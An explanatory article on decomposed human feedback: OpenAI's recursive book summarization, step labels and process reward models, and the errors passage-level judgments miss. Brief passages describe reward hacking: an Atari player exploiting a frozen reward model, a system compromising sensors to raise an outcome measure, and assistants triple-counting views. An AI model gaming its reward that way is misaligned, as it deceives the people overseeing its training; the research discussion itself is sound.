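# Decomposed human feedback in language model training: recursive summarization and step labels

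## What is decomposed human feedback, and why was it tried?

Decomposed human feedback is a way of training AI models in which people judge small pieces of a task and a procedure combines their verdicts into a signal about the whole. Language model developers tried it for work that a person could not easily judge all at once. There are two main cases. In 2021, OpenAI trained a model to summarize entire novels, using people's comparisons of summaries of short passages. In 2022 and 2023, DeepMind and then OpenAI trained models to grade mathematical solutions, using people's marks on individual steps. Here, a *rater* is a person paid to write, compare or label model outputs (the papers also say labeler or annotator). A *local judgment* is a rater's verdict on one small piece, given without judging the whole.

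The obstacle with novels was the time raters needed. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) reported that OpenAI's raters took over 12 hours on average to read a full book and over an hour more to summarize it, more than 50 times as long as they took on one of the small summarizing tasks into which the project divided a book. In the time raters spent on about 100,000 short summaries and comparisons, they could have read and summarized at most 2,000 whole books.

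Long mathematical solutions pose a different difficulty. A computer can check the final answer instantly, but marking it wrong doesn't show where the solution went wrong, and an early error can invalidate all the steps after it. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, pointed out that most of a model's attempts at hard problems contain an error, so learning that another attempt is wrong provides little information.

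### How comparisons train a model

The book project followed a recipe that Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, had worked out at OpenAI on posts from the website Reddit. In one of those posts a 20-year-old asks for tips before a first date, a bicycle trip to the beach. A model that had only learned to imitate human-written summaries produced one that left out the cycling and the nerves; a model trained on human preferences kept both. Nobody has a formula for which summary is better, but a person who has read the post can choose. The recipe turns such choices into training:

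1. The developers take two summaries of the same post, and a rater picks the better one. They repeat this for tens of thousands of pairs.
2. They train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict the picks. It reads a post and a summary and puts out a single number, r. Training adjusts the model so that the chance of a rater preferring summary A to summary B comes out as σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A lead of one point then means a 73% chance that a rater prefers A, and a lead of three points a 95% chance.
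3. The summarizing model writes new summaries, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) shifts the summarizing model toward whatever scores high. A penalty grows as its text drifts away from what the original, imitation-trained model would have written. This keeps the summaries close to the kind of text on which the reward model learned its job.

The developers can then collect comparisons of the new summaries and repeat the process. On Reddit posts, raters preferred the summaries of a small model trained this way to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only by imitation.

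In the third step, though, the summarizing model is rewarded according to a prediction of human judgment, and no person checks its output. The prediction can be wrong, and training can then reinforce outputs that it wrongly scores highly. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from Atari video games. When developers froze a reward model and trained a new player against it, the player's predicted score kept climbing while its actual score plummeted.

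### Scalable oversight

The recipe also assumes that the rater can tell which output is better. Getting a sound training signal when that is hard is called *scalable oversight*, a term from a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues on AI safety problems. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined the problem more ambitiously, as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. Summarizing novels is a mild case, since a rater with 12 hours can do it. OpenAI chose it as practice for harder cases. In its announcement, *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), OpenAI explained that informed evaluation would get harder as models took on more complex tasks, and that its approach was to have people judge outputs with help from other models. The wider problem remains open, and according to *Comprehension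 Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using such oversight protocols in production.

Two proposals from 2018 lay behind the book project. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed *iterated amplification*. Suppose a city must choose between two designs for a transit system. One person's snap judgment may be far from the best, and waiting to see how a design turns out takes a decade. So the person gets help from several copies of the model being trained. One copy estimates construction costs, another forecasts ridership, a third looks for groups of passengers whom a design would serve badly, and the person weighs their findings. The model then learns to give directly the answer that the person and the copies reached together. This makes its copies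 better helpers, so the team reaches better answers, and the cycle repeats. (At first the copies answer at random, so the person is effectively working alone, on questions simple enough to answer without help.) The key assumption is that a person coordinating several copies does better than one copy by itself. The experiments didn't test this with people. On five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, a hand-written algorithm took the human's place, and the model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. Christiano and colleagues wrote that these results didn't show whether humans can break down real tasks.

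In *recursive reward modeling*, which Leike and colleagues proposed, the helpers assist a person in judging an answer rather than producing one. Their example is a model that writes fantasy novels. Rewarding it directly would require someone to read every draft. Instead, models with simpler jobs summarize the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose, and the person uses their reports to rate the novel. The person has trained these helpers by ordinary reward modeling, and each generation of models helps judge the next. The method relies on judging being easier than producing. The list of aspects must also be exhaustive, because training may push any aspect that nobody assesses in an arbitrary direction. And a helper's mistakes must not grow into larger mistakes in the model it helps train, which Leike and colleagues left as an open question.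 If the errors stay bounded, they argued, one can reason about the whole hierarchy as in a proof by induction, where the first model behaves as its user intends and each model that does so helps produce another.

Wu and colleagues described their book summarizer as an instance of iterated amplification that divides the task in a way fixed in advance. They thought it also counted as recursive reward modeling, if the summaries of short passages are seen as helping the rater judge a summary of a longer passage.

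### Judging the reasoning instead of the result

Both proposals are compatible with judging a system by its results. Leike and colleagues even listed this as an advantage of reward modeling, since the user only evaluates outcomes and the learning algorithm determines which actions led to them. Stuhlmüller and Byun, writing for Ought, a nonprofit that was building an AI research assistant, argued for supervising the process instead in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). They distinguished systems trained on how well their final results score from systems built out of steps that people understand and supervise directly.

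Stuhlmüller and Byun's argument is partly practical, because the result of a thirty-year forecast or a policy decision arrives too late to train on, if it arrives at all. They also argued from safety. Any measure of results is a proxy that does not fully separate things that are good from things that merely seem good, and training on it rewards whatever raises the measure. For a capable enough system, the easiest way to raise it might be to compromise a sensor or corrupt an institution. Engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope because they understood its plan and its modules, not because of a record of earlier telescopes of the same type. Stuhlmüller and Byun proposed trusting AI systems on the same basis. If people understand the role of every component and have judged how well it fills that role, there is no final score to game. They called this "safety by construction".

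They acknowledged that the method requires somebody to first break the long task into short ones that make sense independently. They also expected steady pressure to abandon the method, because tuning all the parts together for one overall score can almost always improve that score, though the parts then no longer mean anything on their own.

The same worry arises on a small scale in mathematics, where a model can make a mistake partway through a solution and still reach the correct number. A check of the final answer then rewards the mistake. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, were particularly interested in such cases because solutions with wrong answers are easy to discard, while finding bad reasoning behind a right answer requires reading the solution. They granted that grade-school word problems are too narrow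 a setting for studying some of the safety problems. Lightman and colleagues cited Stuhlmüller and Byun when they called *process supervision* (feedback on each step) "inherently safer" than *outcome supervision* (feedback on the final answer only).

### A tree and a chain

The book project divided its task into a tree. An algorithm cut the text into short passages. A model summarized each passage, then summarized runs of those summaries, and so on until a single summary covered the book. At any point in the tree, a rater could compare two candidate summaries of the same input. Raters had instructions to judge a summary only against that input, even when it consisted of model-written summaries. Raters near the top therefore judged summaries of large parts of a novel without consulting the original text.

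In the mathematical projects, the pieces form a chain. The model writes its solution line by line, with each line counting as a step, and human raters give each step a *step label* marking it as correct or not. Raters read from the top because each step makes sense only given the earlier ones. Combining pieces in the summarization tree requires a model to write a new summary, which a rater can judge in turn, but the steps in a chain can be combined using arithmetic. Lightman and colleagues trained a *process reward model* to predict the step labels, then scored each solution by multiplying the model's probabilities that each step is correct. Ten steps at 95% each give a solution score of about 60%, while a single step at 10% limits the score to at most 10%, however good the other steps are.

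Decomposition saved human labor for novels but added it for mathematics, because a computer could already check final answers, while Lightman and colleagues knew of no simple way to automate step labels. They collected the labels to get more precise feedback, and they also cited safety. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of methods for controlling AI systems that act on their own, notes that the evidence for process reward models comes mainly from mathematics and programming, where a step often has a local answer that can be verified, and that open-ended work often lacks such labels.

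### The claim and its three premises

OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), an announcement by Christiano and Amodei, gives the clearest statement of the idea these projects share. Their example is defending a computer network. No one can judge the entire defense, but a person can split it into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. A person can also do a very small instance of the task, such as telling whether one line in a log file is suspicious. Given those two abilities, they argued, a training signal for the big task can be built from human signals on small ones.

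Raters in the later projects had even less to do. They did not have to decide how to split the work, because an algorithm divided the books and the line breaks in a model's own output divided the solutions. The claim then becomes that people who oversee AI need to be trusted only on small, easy, local judgments, and it rests on three premises.

1. **People judge the pieces reliably.** A rater with a passage and two summaries in front of them picks the better summary, and a rater who comes to a false step marks it as false.
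2. **If the pieces are good, the whole is good.** This can fail even when everybody does their own part competently. *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, an account of Christiano's ideas that he endorsed as reasonable, imagines an operator who wants YouTube to earn more. One group of assistants proposes more views as a subgoal, and another group delivers them by counting every view three times.
3. **Whatever people do not judge is sound.** That covers the cutting into pieces, the combining, and the reward model, which stands between the raters' verdicts and the model that learns from them. Lightman and colleagues observed that a system trained or steered by a reward model is only as reliable as the reward model itself.

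Premise 1 is fairly easy to check, since a developer can give the same piece to two raters and see whether they agree. Premise 2 is harder to check because someone has to judge the whole, which is the work decomposition is supposed to avoid. OpenAI did this in a final test on 40 books, with two raters reading each book in full. In mathematics, a known final answer can partly replace that judgment, but it can't reveal a wrong step in a solution that still reaches the right number.

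## How was a model trained to summarize whole books from judgments of short passages?

OpenAI's book summarizer started as a GPT-3 model, one of the company's large language models of the time, and could process only 2,048 tokens at once. (A token is a fragment of text, on average about three quarters of an English word.) The training books averaged more than 100,000 words, so the model could process at most about 1.5% of a typical book at a time. Human raters could have read whole books, but at great expense.

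Wu and colleagues trained the model in two sizes, with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They took the books from GPT-3's training data and asked raters to skip any that didn't tell a story. They wanted narrative fiction because they expected it to be the hardest kind of book to summarize. A sentence in a novel usually describes a small event, so joining sentences from the text doesn't produce a summary.

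### Two hundred passages, one summary

A short program built the tree of tasks. It passed short texts straight to the model and cut longer ones into chunks, whose joined summaries became a new text to summarize. Summarizing a passage of the book itself is a *leaf task*, at height 0 in the tree. Summarizing a series of summaries is a *composition task*, at height 1 or above. For an average book, the tree looked roughly like this:

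| Height | What the model summarizes | Longest summary allowed | Tasks per book |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A passage of the book, about 600 tokens | 128 tokens | About 200 |
| 1 | 10 to 13 leaf summaries | 192 tokens | About 20 |
| 2 | Up to 8 height-1 summaries | 384 tokens | About 3 |
| 3 | The height-2 summaries | 384 tokens | 1 |

A passage of about 450 words became a summary of at most 100 words or so, and roughly a dozen of these summaries went into each summary at the next level. Books rarely needed a height of 4 or more.

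Shakespeare's *Romeo and Juliet* makes a smaller tree. Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books* gives the word counts from OpenAI's demonstration page. The model turned the play's 25,433 words into 72 leaf summaries totaling 5,809 words, then into 7 summaries totaling 692 words, and finally into one summary of 116 words. Each round shortened the text by a factor of four to nine. A reader who doubts something in the final summary can look for it in the 7 summaries, then in the 72, and then in the play. Wu and colleagues considered this one of the method's main advantages, at least for isolated facts.

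A program was designed to split each book into pieces of similar length. It looked for natural breaks, such as several blank lines in a row or the end of a chapter, but didn't guarantee that the cuts would fall there. It also used a random number to shift the cuts. Raters never judged where the cuts fell, but changing only that number produced significantly different summaries of the same book.

In Wu and colleagues' general scheme, splitting a task is itself a skill, because a person or model has to think of the smaller questions. For a research report on climate change interventions, they might first ask for a list of the most promising ones, and then ask how effective it would be to reduce food waste. With books, the model only had to learn to summarize. The tasks were so alike that one model could do them all, and this worked better than the separate models the researchers first used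 for heights 0 and 1.

A passage from the middle of a novel is hard to summarize without knowing who the characters are, so the program gave the model some *previous context*, its summaries of earlier parts of the book at the same level of the tree. For example, when the model summarized pages 5 and 6, it received the text of those pages along with the summaries of pages 1 to 4. The program included as many of these summaries as would fit, dropping the oldest first. After a 600-token passage and space for the new summary, about 1,300 tokens remained, enough for ten earlier summaries of the maximum length. By the 150th passage, the model would have summaries of recent events but probably not of the opening. A height-1 task had even less room, because its dozen input summaries could fill most of the window. Wu and colleagues also tried including the earlier text instead of summaries, but this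 did worse because so little of the text fit.

### What the raters were asked

The raters mainly wrote summaries, which the researchers called demonstrations, and chose the better of two summaries by the model. They were fluent English speakers, most of them native, and OpenAI paid them by the hour. Many had already worked on the Reddit summaries. A second rater often reviewed a finished task in detail, and the first could reply.

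The same guidelines applied to both. A good summary included what was important without gratuitous details (*coverage*) and reflected the passage faithfully (*accuracy*). Raters judged *coherence* by ignoring the passage and asking whether the summary was confusing, ambiguous or illogical by itself. *Abstraction*, which meant describing larger arcs and themes instead of listing events, mattered mainly higher in the tree, and raters decided how much weight to give it.

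Raters also had to account for differences in length. If one summary had 100 tokens and the other 200, they were to treat those lengths as fixed budgets and pick the summary that used its budget better. Without such a rule, people may prefer the longer summary simply because it contains more, and the model then learns to write as much as it can. In earlier work by Stiennon and colleagues on summarizing Reddit posts, differences in length explained about a third of their largest feedback-trained model's advantage over an imitation-trained model of the same size. In the book project, Wu and colleagues found that length had no significant effect on the quality ratings.

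Raters judged each summary only against its direct input, which in composition tasks could already contain errors. If a leaf summary named the wrong brother as the one who drowns, a height-1 summary that repeated the mistake would count as accurate, and one that named the right brother would count as inaccurate.

Wu and colleagues preferred, in principle, a different rule in which the rater would judge each summary against the whole stretch of the book it covered. The rater would use the lower summaries as an aid and go back to the original whenever they were confusing or contradictory. They thought this might have helped with the accumulation of errors, but decided against it because their models could take in so little text and because it would have complicated their software and made the raters' work somewhat harder.

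That choice makes the project a less direct test of assisted judgment than it may appear. In its announcement, OpenAI described the lower-level summaries as help for people evaluating summaries of books. During training, though, a rater with a composition task judged the new summary only against the lower-level summaries, not as a summary of the book.

Raters usually worked through the opening passages of a book in one go, so they remembered more of the story than the model was given. Wu and colleagues later listed this among their mistakes, because the raters and the model were not doing quite the same task.

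### What a judgment cost

For a leaf task, raters needed about 2.5 minutes to read the passage, 4 to write a summary, and 1.5 to compare two summaries. A demonstration therefore took 6.5 minutes and a single comparison 4. But raters typically compared three summaries of the same passage in pairs, so they read the passage once for three comparisons. Each comparison should then have taken about 2.3 minutes, and in practice the average was 1.8. Comparisons remained about three times as fast as demonstrations at all heights.

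Wu and colleagues also considered ways to collect whole-book data more cheaply, since it cost over 50 times as much. A rater who had finished a novel could write several summaries of it, but the team found it difficult to get distinct ones. Collections of online study guides offer ready-made summaries but typically cover only hundreds of well-known books. The team also expected learning from whole books to be much harder for a model, which would have to work out which of 100,000 words the praise or criticism referred to.

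### From judgments to a trained model

The training followed the method from the Reddit project, but a composition task takes summaries as its input, and those had to be written first. Having people write them all would have been prohibitively expensive, so the researchers generated them by running their best current model on everything below the task in the tree. A rater then summarized those summaries or compared two of the model's attempts to do so.

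The demonstrations came first, and the model learned to imitate them. This is *behavioral cloning*. Comparisons, a reward model and reinforcement learning then followed, as they had on Reddit. In Stiennon and colleagues' formula, which Wu and colleagues took over, the reward for a summary y of an input x is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training writes this summary, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the imitation-trained model would. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty for differing from the imitation-trained model, and most runs used 0.02. If training has made every token in a 100-token summary about 1.65 times as likely, the logarithm is about 50, and multiplying by a β of 0.02 gives a penalty of about one point. The change therefore increases the total reward only if it raises the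 reward model's score by more than that.

The penalty also discourages the model from settling on one way of writing. Wu and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to save work by continuing from an earlier model already trained with reinforcement learning. At some point the model came to strongly favor summaries that began "[X] reflects". From then on, they started each round of reinforcement learning from the latest imitation-trained model instead.

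Each task was a separate reinforcement learning episode, and its reward affected only the summary written for that task. The reward for a leaf summary depended only on how well it summarized its passage, not on whether it improved the book summary. If the summary kept a small detail that became crucial to the plot 200 pages later, it got no extra credit, and a rater comparing summaries of that passage couldn't have known that the detail would matter.

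### Starting with the opening pages

Wu and colleagues didn't train on all parts of the tree from the start, because a model that summarizes its own summaries keeps changing its own input. The composition tasks in its training data contain summaries by an earlier model. As training changes how the model writes, its new leaf summaries stop resembling those earlier ones, and it has to combine a kind of text it hasn't seen before. The researchers called this *auto-induced distributional shift*. It gets worse further into the book, and especially higher in the tree. They didn't measure the effect systematically, but they generally found that more training on leaf tasks led to better-rated summaries at height 1.

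While the model's summaries of passages were still gibberish, there was also little point in paying people to compare summaries built from them. Raters therefore began with only the *first leaves*, the 10 to 13 passages at the beginning of a book. Once the model's summaries of these looked reasonable, the researchers added the height-1 task that combines them. This group of tasks, the *first subtree*, covers about a twentieth of an average book. The researchers then moved on to collecting judgments from the *full tree*, picking a level at random and then a task on that level. They had no formal test for when to move on and did so when they judged the model "good enough".

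### The test on 40 books

For the final evaluation, OpenAI used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, a book review website. All were published too late to be in GPT-3's training data. This was necessary because the model used information from that data in its summaries. When the researchers gave it a version of *Harry Potter* with many of the characters renamed, it still replaced "you-know-who" with Voldemort.

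Two raters read each book, and each wrote a summary. They then scored the models' summaries, and each other's, from 1 to 7. Every version of the model produced three summaries per book. Over 5% of the summaries from the best 175-billion-parameter model received a 6, and over 15% received a 5. According to OpenAI, the average human-written summary received about a 6. The model's summaries included many of the important events but often read like a list, and on average they were still significantly worse than the human ones.

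A model-written summary of Ann Napolitano's *Dear Edward*, a novel about a boy who is the only survivor of a plane crash, received a 6. It follows him from the crash to his aunt and uncle's house and eventually back to the crash site. The best human summary of the same book averaged 6.7. A model-written summary of Suzanne Redfearn's *In an Instant* received a 2. In the book, a girl named Finn watches over her family after dying in an accident. The summary never mentions Finn and has her best friend die instead.

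Nonfiction was easier for the model to summarize, as the researchers had expected. Only 6 of the 40 books were nonfiction, but they ranked first, second, fourth, fifth, seventh and eleventh by the average score of the model's summaries.

Summaries of whole books scored significantly lower than those for any of the separate tasks in the tree. Wu and colleagues did not find this surprising, because the final summary reflects the errors from every level below it. The result is still some of the most direct evidence on whether good summaries of the parts lead to a good summary of the book. Raters could think fairly well of the summaries at each step and much less of the final one. Part of the drop may reflect a different standard, since the people who scored the final summaries had read the book, while those who scored a composition task could judge it only against its input.

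On BookSum, a public collection of books with reference summaries, the larger model beat earlier automatic systems by 3 to 4 points on ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with the reference. Wu and colleagues couldn't rule out that GPT-3 had seen some of the BookSum material.

### Were comparisons better than more written summaries?

On the 40 books, the 175-billion-parameter models trained with reinforcement learning significantly outperformed the one that had only imitated human summaries. For the smaller models the gap was narrower. *Dear Edward* again provides an extreme example. A randomly chosen summary by the large imitation-trained model repeated, over and over, that Edward is famous for being the boy pulled from the wreckage. It received a 1. (That sample used a setting under which the model always picks the likeliest next token. The overall comparison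 used the best setting the researchers had found for each imitation-trained model.)

The models trained with reinforcement learning had also received far more human data, so this result did not show whether comparisons are a better use of raters' time. Wu and colleagues therefore ran a separate experiment with the smaller model, on first leaves only, using the same raters for both kinds of data. A model trained on 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons was about as good as one trained on 10,000 demonstrations. With twice as much data, the model trained on 10,000 of each significantly outperformed the one trained on 20,000 demonstrations.

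A comparison also took only a third as long as writing a summary, so the advantage of comparisons per hour of human work was even larger. They had this advantage even though a comparison contains less than one bit of information and a written summary may contain thousands. The experiment suggests that imitation has diminishing returns once a model writes reasonably well, and that the model then learns more from being told which of its own attempts is better. The researchers did not repeat the experiment at the upper levels of the tree, so it provides no direct evidence about them.

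### The upper levels added little

On the 40 books, models trained only on judgments from the first subtree, which covers the opening pages, did about as well as models trained on judgments from the full tree. The researchers had expected the full tree to produce a better summarizer. The last and most heavily trained of the large full-tree models was noticeably worse than the one before it.

Wu and colleagues offered several possible reasons without settling on one:

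- They had done little tuning of the largest models, because each run was so expensive.
- The summaries that serve as input get worse toward the top of the tree, and raters agreed with each other less when the input was less coherent. If training moves up too early, it learns from noisier judgments.
- Only about a third of the tasks in full-tree reinforcement learning were leaf tasks, although leaves make up the vast majority of a real tree. The best full-tree model did give up some quality at the lower levels to do better at the higher ones.

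None of this explained the last model's decline well, since its summaries had become worse at every height. The imitation-trained model and the reward model behind it had not noticeably deteriorated on lower-level tasks. The researchers couldn't rule out a bug in their code or bad luck.

The result can be seen as encouraging for decomposition. In an Alignment Forum discussion, *Summarizing books with human feedback recursive GPT-3*, a commenter speaking for the project said the main point for AI safety was that the amount of human data needed doesn't grow with the length of the book, or perhaps grows only logarithmically. A book ten times as long needs about one more level in its tree. If a model can learn from the first twentieth of a book how to handle the rest, people may never have to judge the parts that are hardest for them.

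A model trained only on the first subtree has had no feedback on any task above height 1, or on any passage from the middle or end of a book. When it writes the final summary of a novel, it relies entirely on what it learned from the opening pages. Its summaries were about as good as those of a model trained on the full tree, so human oversight of the upper levels contributed nothing measurable. Both models' summaries were much worse than those of a person who had read the book.

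### What became of the method

In VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils model that can summarize books of any length*, OpenAI called the method an effective "recipe" for helping people supervise many other tasks. It had no plans to release the model. The commenter on the Alignment Forum called the project a first experiment in recursive oversight and thought, in retrospect, that the team should probably have gone straight to more complicated ways of splitting the task. For example, if a character from chapter 1 reappears in chapter 2 but isn't mentioned in the summary of chapter 1, the model should be able to query a model that has read chapter 1 to find out who the character is.

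Wu and colleagues took 100 questions about books and films and added the relevant question to the model's instructions at every summarization step, so that it could look for the answer throughout. The final text contained the correct answer to 29 of them, compared with 10 for the ordinary final summaries. Both numbers are probably too low, because a substantial share of the questions were paired with the wrong text. The difference still gives an idea of how much useful information a fixed procedure discards when the question isn't specified in advance.

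By 2023, developers were using the same tree without the training, as *BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) describes. They prompted an off-the-shelf model to summarize chunks and merge the summaries, so they needed no raters. Chang and colleagues called this hierarchical merging and compared it with going through a book in order while updating one running summary. They used GPT-4 to summarize 100 new books both ways and hired people to mark confusing spots. These people marked 353 in the merged summaries and 840 in the running ones, although the running summaries contained more detail. They read only the summaries because checking them against books averaging 190,000 tokens was still too difficult, so the study did not directly evaluate whether the summaries were true to the text. *BookAsSumQA* (2025) still used hierarchical merging for books that exceeded a model's context window.

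Later systems relied less on a fixed procedure. In Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), *Recursive Language Models*, the model writes code to inspect a long input, decides how to divide it, and calls itself on the parts. This allowed it to process inputs more than ten times as long as its context window.

Many models no longer need to divide a novel. In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) had nine models with context windows of over 500,000 tokens summarize 150 novels, and gave them the full text for half of the summaries. The models' summaries emphasized the ends of the books more than Wikipedia's plot summaries did. The researchers measured this by having another model match each summary sentence to the chapters it describes. They showed that model one chapter at a time, because giving it the whole novel risked the same failures they were trying to study.

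## Which errors in book summaries did passage-level judgments miss?

Wu and colleagues attribute the significantly lower scores for whole-book summaries to accumulated errors. The lower scores follow from the rule that raters judge each summary only against its direct input. Until the final test, raters compared only the leaf summaries with the book. A high score at height 2 meant only that the summary was true to several height-1 summaries.

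Omissions are harder to undo than false statements. The model may drop a leaf summary's false statement at a higher level, but it can't recover a fact missing from the leaf summaries, because it never returns to the text. The tree reduces a novel of 100,000 words to fewer than 300, so the model must cut almost everything, and it makes most of these cuts before it has processed the end of the book.

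### A dance that became a proposal

The clearest example comes from Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice*. In one passage, someone asks the main character for her hand. The model's leaf summary reported a request for "her hand in marriage", but the request was for a dance, which is clear only from the rest of the chapter.

A rater with this leaf task would have about 450 words of the novel, summaries of some earlier passages, and two summaries to compare. Suppose that one mentions a marriage proposal and the other leaves the request out. Nothing in the passage contradicts the first, and to a modern reader the phrase suggests marriage. The guidelines also told raters to penalize a summary for omitting something important, and few events in a novel matter more than a proposal. A careful rater could therefore prefer the wrong summary. (Wu and colleagues described only what the model wrote, so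 it is unknown whether a rater ever approved it. Someone who knew the novel, or who had just worked through the preceding pages, might have objected.)

At height 1, the model receives a series of leaf summaries, one of which reports a marriage proposal instead of a request for a dance. A new summary that repeats the proposal counts as accurate under the rules. The mistake is also more likely to be kept than the truth would have been, because a model condensing a dozen summaries into at most 192 tokens would sooner cut a request for a dance than a marriage proposal. The error can also carry over into summaries of later passages, since the program supplied earlier summaries as context.

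Wu and colleagues saw this as a general weakness of their training setup. Decomposition assumes that people or models can complete the parts of a task independently, and the researchers doubted that this assumption holds for summarizing books.

### Errors that a single passage could reveal

Wu and colleagues listed the problems that raters and researchers reported in the summaries, roughly in order of frequency and severity. Confusion between characters came first. The model attributed actions to the wrong characters and got their relationships wrong. Sometimes it gave the protagonist the name of a minor character or of the author.

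Passage-level judgments mostly missed errors that a rater with the right passage could catch. If Anna slams the door in the passage but the summary says Maria did, a rater can spot the mistake without reading the rest of the novel. Yet such errors were the most common and serious complaint about the finished summaries, so an error visible in a single passage may still get through training. One possible reason is that a comparison records only which summary is better. If both summaries confuse the same two characters, the rater still has to pick one, and their choice doesn't record the mistake. The researchers also collected more specific feedback, in which raters highlighted the words that were wrong. In a brief trial, training on these highlights first did not improve the reward model.

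Wu and colleagues thought that long dialogues, misread pronouns and the joining of summaries likely added to the confusion. When the program joins summaries, a sentence such as "He leaves her" that was clear in its own leaf summary can seem to refer to the wrong man because of the summary before it.

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* includes five summaries with overall ratings from 2 to 6 out of 7. The books were chosen at random from those with a summary at the desired rating. All five summaries came from the large model trained with feedback on only the opening pages of books. In the one rated 2, of *In an Instant*, Vance is the brother of a boy named Oz, but according to the best human-written summary, he is the boyfriend of Oz's sister. A girl named Mo also dies in the first paragraph of the model's summary and attends a wedding in the last, a contradiction that a reader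 can spot without opening the book.

Another kind of outside material came from GPT-3's earlier training. A rater noticed that a summary of *The Ballad of Songbirds and Snakes*, a prequel to the *Hunger Games* trilogy, included characters who appear only in the trilogy. A rater with the relevant passage could have noticed that these characters weren't in it.

### Errors that only other passages reveal

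A mystery novel depends on details whose importance becomes clear later, and Wu and colleagues expected decomposition to handle these badly. One of the published samples, a summary of Jennifer Weiner's *Big Summer*, shows this problem. The novel's heroine, Daphne, agrees to promote a clothing line whose designer, Leela Thakoon, turns out to be a murderer. The model's summary begins with Daphne's new job at "Leef Fashion" but doesn't mention who runs it. When the summary names Leela as the suspected killer near the end, a reader can't tell that she runs the company. Her name could have dropped out at any level of the tree. A rater who had only the opening passages would have had little reason to insist on it, because naming only the company was a reasonable way to save words. Raters who had read the novel still gave this summary a 5.

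Flashbacks cause a related problem. Yaa Gyasi's *Transcendent Kingdom* moves back and forth through the life of Gifty, a neuroscientist whose brother Nana dies of an overdose. In the model's summary, which received a 3, a brother named Buzz dies of a heroin overdose three months after the parents immigrate to America. In the next paragraph, Nana becomes a basketball player, gets addicted to painkillers and also dies of a heroin overdose. The human-written summary has one brother and one death. A rater can't place a memory in the right decade if the passage doesn't date it, and a rater at a higher level can't tell from the summaries whether two accounts of an overdose describe the same one.

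Even the summary of *Dear Edward* that received a 6 contains a mistake of this kind. In it, Edward, the only survivor of a plane crash, receives a letter from a man named Mark about the money Mark has left him. In the human-written summary, Mark's brother passes the money on. The model's sentence looks odd only to a reader who remembers that Mark was a passenger on the plane.

Science fiction and fantasy were especially difficult, because the model often left out the details that explain an imaginary world. A book may explain a rule of its world once and rely on it for hundreds of pages, so a rater judging a later passage sees only the rule's consequences.

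### Errors that only the whole book reveals

A book summary can miss a major theme even when every passage-level judgment is correct. Wu and colleagues describe a book in which love or resentment builds up through small details. Each detail is too minor for a chapter summary, so the model leaves it out. The guidelines penalize gratuitous detail, so a rater who follows them should approve the omission. After two hundred such decisions, the theme is missing from the final summary. More careful raters wouldn't help, because none of the judgments was a mistake. Wu and colleagues suspected that letting a model learn how to divide the task might not solve this either.

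The raters' second most common complaint was that the model couldn't pick out what was important, so many summaries missed the essence of the story. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. Another summary, by the model trained only to imitate human summaries, mentioned a woman named Laura who had breast cancer. Laura may well have been the most important person in her passage. A leaf rater judges what is important within a page or two, which can be quite different from what is important in the whole book.

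The published summary of Brit Bennett's *The Vanishing Half*, which received a 4, has a milder form of the same flaw. The novel follows twin sisters from a town of light-skinned Black people, one of whom, Stella, hides her origins and marries a white man. The summary mentions that Stella has lied to her husband about her family and enjoys a comfortable life, but it omits the reason for the lie: she is living as a white woman. The imitation-trained model's summary of the same book includes this fact, so recursive summarization could preserve it. Raters gave the summary that omitted it a 5 for accuracy, and every sentence about Stella's marriage may be true.

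### Following a claim back to the book

The tree makes some errors much easier to find, because a reader can trace a doubtful claim to its source, as with *Romeo and Juliet*. To check the supposed marriage proposal, a reader would go through at most about 5,000 tokens, less than 4% of an average training book, and find the words about her hand. A few more pages would show whether they were a proposal.

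A reader can trace a specific claim in a summary back to its source. When the summary omits something, such as a presidency, there is no claim to trace, and a remark about the mood of a whole novel may have no single source. The intermediate summaries do preserve some of what the final one loses. When Wu and colleagues had a separate model answer questions about books and films from the summaries, it did better with those one level below the top than with the final summary.

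People or models can also consult the original text at an earlier stage. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) tested giving the model supporting passages from the source when it merges summaries. The results were generally more faithful to the source according to automatic scores, which human annotators checked on only one book.

### What readers noticed without the book

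Chang and colleagues studied GPT-4 summaries, which show what splitting and merging do without OpenAI's passage-level training. Four annotators worked without the books and wrote down a question about each confusing spot.

Most of the confusing spots were confusing because information was missing. In merged summaries, the annotators found about 3.7 mentions of a person, place or object per 100 sentences that left something essential unexplained, and another 2.3 such mentions of an event. In one summary, "a mysterious man" introduces the hero to a doctrine called Arrivalism, and the annotator wanted to know who the man was. When the annotators checked marks on books they hadn't worked on, they agreed with about 80% of the marks.

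The running summaries contained more errors of every type except contradictions, which occurred about once per 100 sentences in both running and merged summaries. In one case, the hero marries his brother to a woman who appears to be their mother. In direct comparisons, annotators preferred the running summary's level of detail 83% of the time and the merged summary's 11%, but they preferred the merged summary overall by 54% to 44%. A summary that leaves more out also has fewer loose ends, so a reader without the book may see the omissions as an improvement.

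### What readers noticed when they knew the book

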